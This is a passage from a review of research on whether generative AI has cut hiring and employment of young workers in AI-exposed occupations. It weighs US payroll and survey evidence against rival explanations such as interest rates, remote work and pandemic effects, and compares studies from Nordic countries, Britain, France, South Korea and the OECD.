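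Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. But young workers' hiring rates in these two groups of occupations began to diverge after 2022.

Employment in an age group can shrink even when fewer workers leave their employers, because the group also needs new hires to replace those who age out of it. Suppose exposed jobs employ 400 workers aged 22 to 25, of whom 100 turn 26 in a year and another 80 leave their employers. Employers need to hire 180 people to keep the group at 400 (ignoring anyone who turns 22 in the job). If the number leaving falls to 70 but hires fall to 155, the group shrinks by 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether young workers had begun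 to age out of the group faster, or to switch more often between exposed and less exposed occupations, and found no meaningful change in either.

The records count any new match between a worker and a firm as a hire, so they don't distinguish a 24-year-old moving from one bank to another from a graduate starting a first job. Some of the missing hires may therefore be young people who stayed with their employer. The records also count both dismissals and resignations as separations, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

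### Automating and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate automating from complementary use. They estimated how employment in an occupation changed with its levels of automating, complementary and overall use, taking all three into account at once.

For 22- to 25-year-olds, automating use was the only measure clearly linked to employment growth. Growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use, a typical difference between occupations. The link was weaker at older ages, at about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from zero for people over 40. With more recent usage records, which include use of Claude through other companies' software, growth for the youngest group was about 8 points lower.

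Complementary use of AI had no detectable link with young people's employment in either set of records. Among workers aged 41 to 49, a one standard deviation increase in complementary use was associated with employment growth about 2.4 points higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise these results as flat or rising employment where AI complements workers. The increase is mainly among experienced workers, so there is little evidence here that complementary AI is creating jobs for beginners.

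The researchers consider the difference by age their most direct evidence on how AI affects employment. But it comes from one company's users, and Claude itself classified their conversations. People hardly use Claude in the occupations with the least complementary use, so those occupations are a poor guide to what happens when AI is present but does not help. The results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little use.

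### Measuring codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test of the codified-knowledge theory depends on how they scored occupations, which their paper describes in two ways. According to the main text, the codified index is based on required schooling and on fields such as mathematics and law, and the tacit index on required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. According to the appendix, they used GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to score 7,514 job titles from their descriptions, rating each from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge.

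The appendix then averages the scores within each occupation and sorts occupations into four groups by whether they are above or below the average on each score. The scores reproduce the split between young workers, who did worse in occupations high in codified knowledge, and older workers, who did better in those high in tacit knowledge.

The result for young workers may be less informative than it appears because of the method. A language model used to find knowledge "taught through education" will tend to select much the same jobs as one used to find tasks a language model can do. The codified score may then be partly another measure of AI exposure, in which case it would show a decline among young workers for the same reasons as the first measure.

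### Base pay and earnings

Base pay has grown at a similar rate in more and less exposed occupations, but averages can mislead. When a firm stops hiring beginners, its average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise, because the remaining employees have been there longer and earn more.

To get around this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages and the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Young new hires' starting pay had no obvious relationship with AI exposure, so those who get exposed jobs seem to start on much the same base pay as before.

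Pay figures for an occupation leave out people who end up in a different one. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau study from September 2026, groups new graduates by the subject of their degree instead of by their job. It reports that the graduates most exposed to AI saw initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average earnings of computing graduates without changing the starting salary of programmers. For young people choosing what to study, earnings by degree subject are probably more relevant than pay by occupation.

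### Government records by industry

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau study, avoids relying on ADP's clients by using the bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on administrative records that match workers to employers. The indicators do not include occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas, by their exposure to AI.

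Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. Over the next ten quarters, their employment there fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, mainly because of the fall in hiring. Their employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Hiring of young people to replace workers who had left also dropped abruptly compared with that of older people in the same industries. A few sectors dominate the most exposed group, but Tucker found the link between exposure and lower youth hiring across most of the economy.

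By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered. A recovered rate can still mean fewer hires, because the rate divides hires by the number of young people already employed, and that number had shrunk. For example, an industry with 1,000 young workers that hires 400 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If its young workforce falls by 12% to 880, a 40% rate means only 352 hires a year, 48 fewer than before.

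Tucker's data cover far more employers than ADP's sample but have less detail about jobs. A receptionist, a programmer and a cleaner at the same software firm all count as working in an exposed industry, so the study cannot show that the exposed jobs disappeared. If they did, those jobs must have fallen by more than 12%, because the industry's other jobs dilute the average. The 12% is not directly comparable with ADP's 19%, because the two figures cover different ages and periods and use different definitions of exposure.

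### Firms that adopt AI

None of the studies so far observes whether an employer uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify employers that do, using online CVs and job adverts from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at the adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly through slower hiring, while senior employment did not.

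This comes closer to showing what employers do once they have AI, but the firms chose whether to adopt it. A company that recruits AI specialists may have been planning to hire fewer junior staff anyway. The method also puts firms in the comparison group if their staff use ChatGPT but they haven't advertised for an AI specialist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to other problems with such studies, including that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI.

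### Job starts and unemployment in the household survey

The government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, includes people without jobs and employees of firms of every size. Massenkoff and McCrory used it to track how often 22- to 25-year-olds start new jobs. After ChatGPT's release, they entered the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower on average than in 2022, while their entry into unexposed occupations held steady. The rate did not fall in this way for workers over 25. The 14% drop was barely statistically significant, because few young people in the survey start a job in any one month.

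The drop in young people starting AI-exposed jobs has not yet led to a clear rise in graduate unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the same survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose these months because unemployment among new graduates is especially high in summer, and because 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. The graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

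They also allowed for graduates who had given up looking. Adding people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

These findings are compatible with the payroll records. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a warehouse is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. The survey is also small enough to miss a modest increase in unemployment.

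## How much of the US decline is due to AI?

Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen 19% behind, but these occupations also employ more graduates, allow more remote work and did unusually well early in the pandemic. Any of these differences could help explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their figures descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

They tested several other explanations by adding controls. For example, they controlled for remote work by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones that offer a similar amount of remote work. If the gap shrinks, remote work may explain part of it. The table shows the difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed quintiles of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

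| Control | Difference (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | –17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | –17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | –15.2 | ±9 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | –17.3 | ±8 |
| Share of graduates | –9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote work in adverts and share of graduates | –8.0 | ±11 |

Only controlling for education makes much difference. But a control can't fully account for a factor that is measured poorly, and critics using other data have found that interest rates and remote work played larger roles.

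### Interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which develops AI, argue that rising interest rates are the most plausible cause of the decline. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. They found that job adverts for the quintile most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile and under 2% in the least exposed.

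They also doubt that firms could have replaced beginners so quickly. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch its version of ChatGPT for companies, with assurances about data security, until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

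Interest rates could explain the gap only if they hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using Zens and colleagues' estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. However, the estimates predate 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not separate workers by age, so they may not show how the 2022 rate increases affected young office workers.

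In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker traced how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to mid-2025, or at most 3 points of the 12% fall Tucker estimated. Tucker found no evidence that they could explain how abruptly hiring dropped in the most exposed industries.

Interest rates look more important in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the risk that workers in an occupation claim unemployment insurance. The risk in AI-exposed occupations, relative to others, was higher on average after ChatGPT's release than before it. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis let the effect of AI exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. But because there is only one national interest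 rate, this method would also attribute to it the effect of anything else that began to hurt exposed occupations in 2022 and persisted. Interest rates alone also can't easily explain why the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

### The end of the pandemic boom

Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than others. Frank and colleagues' main finding is that this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The risk in exposed occupations then levelled off after the release, when it would be expected to rise further if AI were the cause.

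Unemployment claims data leave out many new graduates because they do not qualify for benefits, so Frank and colleagues also analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT's release, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already getting less than their usual share of the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI. They were also getting less than their usual share of well-paid jobs, which suggests that graduates' problems went beyond AI-exposed work.

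Job adverts show similar timing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found that adverts for exposed occupations fell behind others before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stabilised after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior adverts fell roughly in parallel. This is evidence against employers cutting junior hiring in particular, although Westby and colleagues found a larger fall for junior software developers. A parallel fall can still hurt young people more, because people who already have jobs depend less on vacancies.

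The payroll records also contain a pre-trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed quintile between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise by about November 2022. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level. If firms had only been correcting for pandemic over-hiring, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

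Over-hiring could have a longer effect if the people hired in the boom are still in their jobs. Someone who started at 23 in 2021 was about 28 in 2026 and may hold a position that would otherwise have gone to a beginner. If so, employment of people in their late twenties should have risen in exposed occupations, but it fell by about 5 points relative to the least exposed occupations.

The critics have a stronger case about 2022 and 2023. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that when they adjusted for shocks to each firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

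### Tax rules on research spending

From 2022, US firms had to spread the tax deduction for domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years. Suppose a company earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers' salaries. Under the old rules, it would have had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of them in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 that it has already spent.

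Frank and colleagues suggest that this made firms hire fewer technical staff, but they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the effect. Any such effect can explain little of the overall gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap when they excluded computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms. These results also count against the explanation that the gap comes from a slump confined to the technology industry.

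### Remote work

Remote work gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff, because beginners are harder to supervise when colleagues work from home and may learn more slowly. It also spread through much the same occupations as AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often job adverts offered remote or hybrid work. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

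They then studied 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, using mostly LinkedIn profiles. The table shows how many percentage points the junior share of new hires fell for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | –1.34 | –0.41 |
| Remote work | –1.69 | –1.42 |

When Lambert and Schindler considered AI and remote work together, most of the apparent effect of AI disappeared and most of the effect of remote work remained. Regressions like this tend to overstate the effect of whichever factor the researchers measured better. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI measure is a rating of what a model might do. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI ratings would have to be implausibly inaccurate for it to explain their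 result.

They also compared firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that did not, matching them on exposure to remote work and AI. The junior share of new hires later fell by about one percentage point more at the firms that had advertised these jobs. They had no comparable record of which firms used AI, so they could not run the same test for AI. They do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

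Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15 points. AI-exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that cannot be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work is unlikely to explain that. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

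The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used seniority labels that a data company assigned based on job titles and work histories, while the Stanford team counted young people by age. If a bank stops hiring "junior analysts" and hires 24-year-olds as "analysts", the junior share may fall in the first dataset without the number of young workers falling in the second. LinkedIn profiles and ADP's clients also cover different parts of the workforce.

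Remote work and AI may not be separate causes. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate routine tasks in a form that machines can read. If AI replaced beginners more easily because their firms had gone remote, some jobs were lost only because both changes happened, and no regression can correctly divide those losses between the two.

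### Weaker schooling and the education control

The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so young people may have started work with weaker skills. If so, employers would have had most reason to cut hiring in occupations exposed to AI, where graduates are concentrated. The timing supports this explanation only partly, because people aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 16 to 19 when schools closed, but those who were 22 to 25 in early 2023 had been 19 to 22 and had mostly finished school.

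Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea by comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates, which halved the estimate from –0.18 to –0.09 (18 points to 9). An invented example shows how this can happen. It gives changes in young people's employment, with the starting number of jobs in brackets.

| Occupations | Less exposed to AI | More exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few graduates | +10% (900) | +1% (300) |
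| Many graduates | –5% (100) | –14% (700) |
| All | +8.5% | –9.5% |

Overall, the exposed occupations did 18 points worse. Within each row, the difference is only 9 points. The other 9 points arise because most exposed jobs are graduate jobs, and graduate jobs did worse at both levels of exposure.

Whether those 9 points are due to AI depends on why graduate jobs did worse. If the cause was weaker schooling or some other shock to graduates, education is a confounder, because it affects employment and is correlated with AI exposure. In that case, controlling for education gives a better estimate of AI's effect.

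But AI may be why graduate jobs did worse. Formal education mainly supplies codified knowledge, which the Stanford team theorizes is what AI replaces best. The exposure score captures this only roughly, so AI might replace more of a graduate trainee's work than of a clerk's with the same score. The share of graduates would then reflect some exposure to AI that the score misses, and controlling for that share would remove part of AI's effect. In that case, 18 would be closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems reasonable because the regression doesn't show which explanation is right.

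The control also makes comparison difficult because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no barely exposed graduate jobs to compare with the highly exposed ones. This helps explain why the margin of error grows to 10 points, slightly more than the estimate itself. Among firms with records since 2021, the control narrows the gap even more, from 19 points to 6.

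Other evidence is mixed. In occupations where under 30% of workers are graduates, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed, which disrupted university teaching cannot easily explain. In occupations where over 70% are graduates, young people's employment fell overall and AI exposure made less difference, as one would expect from a problem affecting graduates generally.

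Frank and colleagues used university syllabuses to test whether AI had made codified knowledge less useful. If it had, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks should have had a harder time finding work after ChatGPT's release. These graduates found work slightly faster, by 0.024 standard deviations for each standard deviation of such coursework. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the effect is tiny and students choose their own courses.

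### A general freeze in hiring

A hiring freeze at all levels can look like a cut aimed at beginners. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

Several findings suggest that the problem is wider than AI. Ozimek and Goldschlag, whose think tank also published Iscenko and Curto Millet's essay, found that the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job had fallen among both graduates and non-graduates, and slightly more among non-graduates. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers together made up only about 3% of young workers before ChatGPT's release, too few for AI to explain the fall among non-graduates. In *Class of 2026*, the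 Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, also blames a low rate of hiring. It notes that young graduates are less likely to be in jobs that need no degree than in 2017.

A general hiring freeze could widen the employment gap between more and less AI-exposed occupations even if it affected all occupations equally. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and employment at ages 22 to 25 depends heavily on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at jobs that need no degree, and at workers aged 18 to 21, an age at which hiring patterns in exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike. They found a similar divergence in both groups. The freeze probably made matters worse for beginners, but it does not seem to explain why exposed occupations did so much worse than others.

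According to Higher Ed Dive, Rodgers and Kassens attributed roughly one-third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills needed in AI jobs. They measured this demand by counting adverts that asked for skills such as machine learning, so their estimate does not directly measure jobs lost to AI. CIO Dive reports that they cautioned that such adverts do not show whether firms are using AI to automate jobs.

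### A smaller gap in national surveys

Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households. The margin of error for the survey's estimate runs from a relative fall of 5.5 points to a relative rise of 1.1, so the survey is compatible with no gap. Counting only full-time employees in the survey, as ADP's sample does, hardly changes the result.

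The two sources agree in one part of the economy and contradict each other in another.

| Sector | ADP (points) | Survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | –23.1 | –21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | –7.4 | +24.5 |

The agreement in professional, information and financial services is good evidence that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind there. But we can infer little from it about the country as a whole, because young people whom ADP's clients no longer hire may find similar work elsewhere, such as in a hospital outside the sample.

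Some of the discrepancy may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed its estimates of immigration in 2024, which altered each respondent's weight. Without weights the gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The survey comparison also stops in 2024, before much of the widening in the payroll records. The monthly household survey is more recent but too small for this comparison.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI

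Because so many changes affected exposed occupations at once, researchers would like to compare similar firms that do and do not use AI. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) combined job adverts with data on AI adoption and found no reduction in adverts at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. The study counted all adverts together, so a firm that replaced ten adverts for junior analysts with ten for engineers would show no change.

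Hosseini and Lichtinger separated junior from senior staff and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, which can bias the result in either direction. A fast-growing firm may adopt AI while it is hiring, which would hide a loss of junior jobs. A firm under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI while reducing hiring, which would exaggerate the loss. Frank and colleagues point out that in Hosseini and Lichtinger's overall figures, junior employment had already begun to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022.

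AI's effect usually looks smaller than it is when the comparison group includes unrecorded AI use, or when firms cut junior hiring before they adopt AI.

Competition between firms can even reverse the result. Suppose two firms each employ 100 juniors and split a market equally. One adopts AI, needs 20% fewer juniors per sale, and takes a quarter of its rival's customers. Its sales rise by 25%, so it still employs 100 juniors (125 × 0.8), while the rival needs only 75. The adopter appears to have protected its junior jobs, although AI has cut the total from 200 to 175.

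### The range of effects the US data allow

The estimates for the most exposed occupations range from no effect to a loss of about 18% of young people's jobs since November 2022. The upper figure is based on the assumption that, without AI, these occupations would have kept pace with the least exposed ones. That is unlikely, given the Stanford team's view that other factors contributed to the early decline. The loss could also be larger than 18%, because the estimate has a margin of error of 7 percentage points and exposed occupations might otherwise have grown faster than the rest.

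The national survey to 2024 and the payroll estimate that includes all three controls are both consistent with AI having had no effect. But if AI had no effect, something else must explain why the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, why it also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, and why young people lost the most ground in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Neither remote work, schooling nor interest rates easily explains all three.

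A loss of 5 to 10% among ADP's clients is easier to defend than either extreme, though no single study establishes it, and the national figure is probably lower. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's summary that AI "is not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

These percentages apply only to exposed occupations. In the ADP sample, the two most exposed quintiles of occupations accounted for 57% of young workers' jobs in November 2022. The average gap across those two quintiles is about 16 points without controls and 8 with the education control. If AI caused the whole gap, it would have removed about 9 exposed jobs for every 100 young workers by the first estimate, or 5 by the second. Some people who missed out on those jobs will have found other work.

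## Do other countries show the same decline in young hiring?

Some countries do, but not all. Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs has fallen behind in Sweden but not in Finland. In Norway, a gap may have opened only in 2025. Young people's employment in these jobs also fell in Denmark, but firms' use of AI does not seem to be the reason.

The best evidence comes from these four Nordic countries. Their governments hold monthly records on almost every employee, so researchers can follow a whole workforce instead of one payroll company's clients.

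### Sweden

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) followed staff at Swedish employers with at least five workers from January 2019 to June 2025. It compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with all others at the same employer in the same month. By the first half of 2025, employment in the exposed jobs had fallen relative to other jobs by 5.5% for 22- to 25-year-olds and by 4.9% for 26- to 30-year-olds. Employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3%, but it was already rising before ChatGPT.

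The decline for the youngest group began only in early 2024. It averages 1% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, no more than the differences between exposed and other jobs before the release. The 5.5% figure is well outside that earlier range.

The average fall was larger for young women, at 1.6%, than for young men, at 0.7%. Lodefalk and colleagues attribute about a third of the difference to the occupations women work in, such as payroll administration, where 82% of staff are women. In a later article for ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues put that share at two-fifths. They are cautious about the rest of the difference because young men's employment in less exposed jobs was also shrinking, which makes the men's relative decline look smaller.

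A more serious problem is how the study identifies occupations. The researchers took them from an annual register, and their data from it end in 2023. For later months, they used each worker's most recent known occupation and dropped anyone who had none. The share of workers without an occupation code rose from about 10% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

Under this method, a student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 still counts as a shop worker. Such errors seem more likely to make the measured decline too large than too small, although Lodefalk and colleagues argue the opposite. Suppose exposed occupations employ 100 young Swedes, and each year 20 leave or turn 26 and 20 new graduates replace them. Employment has not changed, but a study without data on the graduates' new occupations counts only 80.

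The errors begin in 2024, when the decline appears. They would also affect people in their late twenties, because the typical Swedish graduate is 27 or 28. The workers with no code may come mainly from less exposed jobs, since only 13% of the young people who first appeared in the records in 2023 were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 28% of all workers. That would reduce the problem of missing codes, but not of outdated ones. The Swedish decline may be real, but its size is much less certain than the narrow margin of error suggests.

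### Finland

Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the American payroll study with tax records on about 1.29 million private-sector employees a month, up to September 2025. They used the same AI exposure scores and similar age groups. Employment of people in their late twenties dipped after 2022, but by about as much in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed, and pay did not diverge either.

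They also compared jobs within the same firm, as the American and Swedish studies did. If anything, young people's employment rose slightly in the more exposed jobs. This comparison covers only firms with at least ten employees in each age group every month, so it leaves out small employers. The simple headcounts don't have this restriction, and they show no gap either.

### Norway

In Norway, employers state each worker's occupation in their monthly reports, which avoids the Swedish problem. Using these reports, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) found in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* that private-sector employment grew by 0.1% in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. The number of software developers aged 21 to 30 fell by about 18% relative to the population of that age. But across all highly exposed occupations, employment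 of this age group did not fall behind.

In Norway, the estimate for ages 21 to 30 is a relative rise of 2%, with a range from a fall of 2% to a rise of 7%. A decline like the American one would probably have shown up. The American gaps were 18 points at ages 22 to 25 and 5 points at ages 26 to 30. If the younger group makes up two-fifths of the Norwegian sample, those gaps would average about 10 points by the end of the period, or about 5 points over the whole period if they grew steadily.

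However, the two sets of occupations had not followed parallel trends before ChatGPT's release. Hernæs and Kostøl therefore calculated a second range, which allows the trends to diverge after the release by as much as the largest divergence before it. This range runs from a fall of 38% to a rise of 74%, so it rules out very little.

They also applied the American study's design to full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in larger firms. Employment in the most and least exposed quintiles moved together until early 2025. The most exposed quintile fell behind from that spring, and the gap was about 30% by February 2026. This gap is larger than the American one, but it comes from the last ten months of data and has a wide margin of error. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT, the gap is only about 3% and indistinguishable from zero.

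The late gap could be noise, but another result gives a reason to take it seriously. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by how much people use Claude to automate the work, young people's employment in higher- and lower-ranked occupations also began to diverge in the second half of 2025. The divergence was less pronounced when they ranked occupations by how much people use Claude to complement their work.

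Facius and Iacono studied the same age group with Norwegian records from 2015 to March 2025. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, they found a slight fall in exposed occupations that was not statistically significant. Their data end just before the gap appears in the other study, so the two results do not conflict.

### Denmark

The Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian studies rank occupations by exposure to AI but don't measure who uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers about their AI use and linked the answers to Danish employment records. They compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users, and made the same comparison between workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2%. Kauhanen and Rouvinen note that the finding of no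 effect also holds for early-career jobs.

Low adoption does not explain this result. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the research institute that published a version of the paper, reports that the surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Employers encouraged chatbot use for about 43% of the workers and banned it for only 6%. Where employers encouraged use, offered training and provided a company chatbot, 93% of workers used one. Even daily users saw no effect on their earnings, though Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite figures suggesting that only about one worker in ten used a chatbot daily where employers encouraged it.

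In Denmark, early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, much as it did in the United States, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms' adoption of AI was not driving the fall. This is the most direct evidence from any country against AI as the cause of the early decline, because it tests the effect of adoption itself.

Like the American comparisons of adopters, the Danish study can miss jobs lost at competing firms or at employers that stop hiring beginners before they adopt AI. Its records also end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own with much reliability.

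### Britain, Germany, France and South Korea

Evidence from larger countries mostly points to fewer openings for beginners. In Britain, Klein Teeselink found that firms with more AI exposure cut junior positions, while senior positions hardly changed. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report the effect as 0.4% fewer junior positions for each standard deviation of exposure. Lodefalk and colleagues, citing the same study, report a 5.8% fall in junior roles, presumably from a different comparison. In Germany, Storm and colleagues found no job losses on average, according to Kauhanen and Rouvinen. Workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, while less expert workers, often including juniors, faced a higher risk of displacement.

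Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite Palladino and colleagues, who found in French records of permanent contracts that young people in highly exposed jobs had both fewer hires and fewer terminated contracts. Headcounts could miss this change. If a bank hires 50 fewer young people in a year and 50 fewer leave, it still employs the same number. The young people already there are more secure, but the next graduates have 50 fewer openings.

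In South Korea, leading technology companies have largely stopped recruiting graduates in annual cohorts. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, report that adverts for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% of adverts were for entry-level positions. They also cite the Bank of Korea, which describes the change as biased towards senior workers. The Bank says that wages adjust slowly and firms keep their existing staff, so the change hurts people trying to get hired. Without a comparison with jobs less exposed to AI, the IT figures cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of a slump in the industry.

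The table compares the studies that measure an effect on young people or on AI users.

| Country | Data | What the study compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Whole workforce, to June 2025 | Exposed and other jobs at the same employer | 5.5% fall at ages 22–25 |
| Finland | Private-sector employees, to September 2025 | More and less exposed jobs, overall and within firms | No gap |
| Norway (Hernæs and Kostøl) | Private-sector employees, to February 2026 | Most and least exposed jobs, overall and within firms | No gap at ages 21–30; uncertain gap at 22–25 from spring 2025 |
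| Norway (Facius and Iacono) | Employer and employee records, to March 2025 | Jobs with high and low exposure | Slight fall at ages 22–25, not significant |
| Denmark | Surveys linked to employment records, to December 2024 | Users and non-users of AI, and their workplaces | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Britain | Online CVs and job adverts | More and less exposed firms | Fewer junior positions |
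| France | Permanent contracts | Hires and terminations in exposed jobs | Both lower for young people |

### The OECD's assessment

The OECD looked for a common pattern in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. It concluded, mainly from the timing, that the role of language models in young people's difficulties so far "appears to be limited".

The OECD used LinkedIn data on how fast firms were hiring people with AI skills to date the spread of AI. By this measure, firms began to use language models intensively between mid-2023 and early 2024. If AI were the main reason for graduates' worsening position, the gap between their unemployment rate and everyone else's should have begun to widen faster around then. That did not happen in any of the countries. Among young people without degrees, the gap began to grow at about that time only in the United States. In Canada and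 the euro area it was flat from early 2024, and in Australia it began to shrink that year.

The results for job adverts were similar. The OECD compared adverts for the occupations most and least exposed to language models and found no break at the end of 2023. American adverts for junior positions also showed no break.

This is good evidence against a large, sudden rise in youth unemployment caused by AI across rich countries. It is weaker evidence against a gradual loss of entry-level jobs in some occupations, because unemployment rates miss graduates who take other work and job adverts do not show the age of the person hired. The hiring of AI specialists may also be a poor guide to when ordinary office staff began using chatbots. The OECD calls the conclusion preliminary and says the broad figures may hide substantial effects in particular occupations.

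The OECD suggests several other causes that began earlier. Firms can move digital work to cheaper countries, and many now put more weight on demonstrated skills than on degrees. Older people are working longer, which may leave fewer management posts to fill. In Canada, a record rise in temporary residents in 2023 also increased the number of working-age young people.

### Dismissal rules, seniority and contracts

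Countries with stricter dismissal rules do not consistently show smaller declines in young hiring, so these rules do not appear to protect young people from AI. Norway and Sweden both protect employees strongly but have different results. The decline in occupations exposed to AI appears in Sweden and also in Denmark, which has a flexible labour market.

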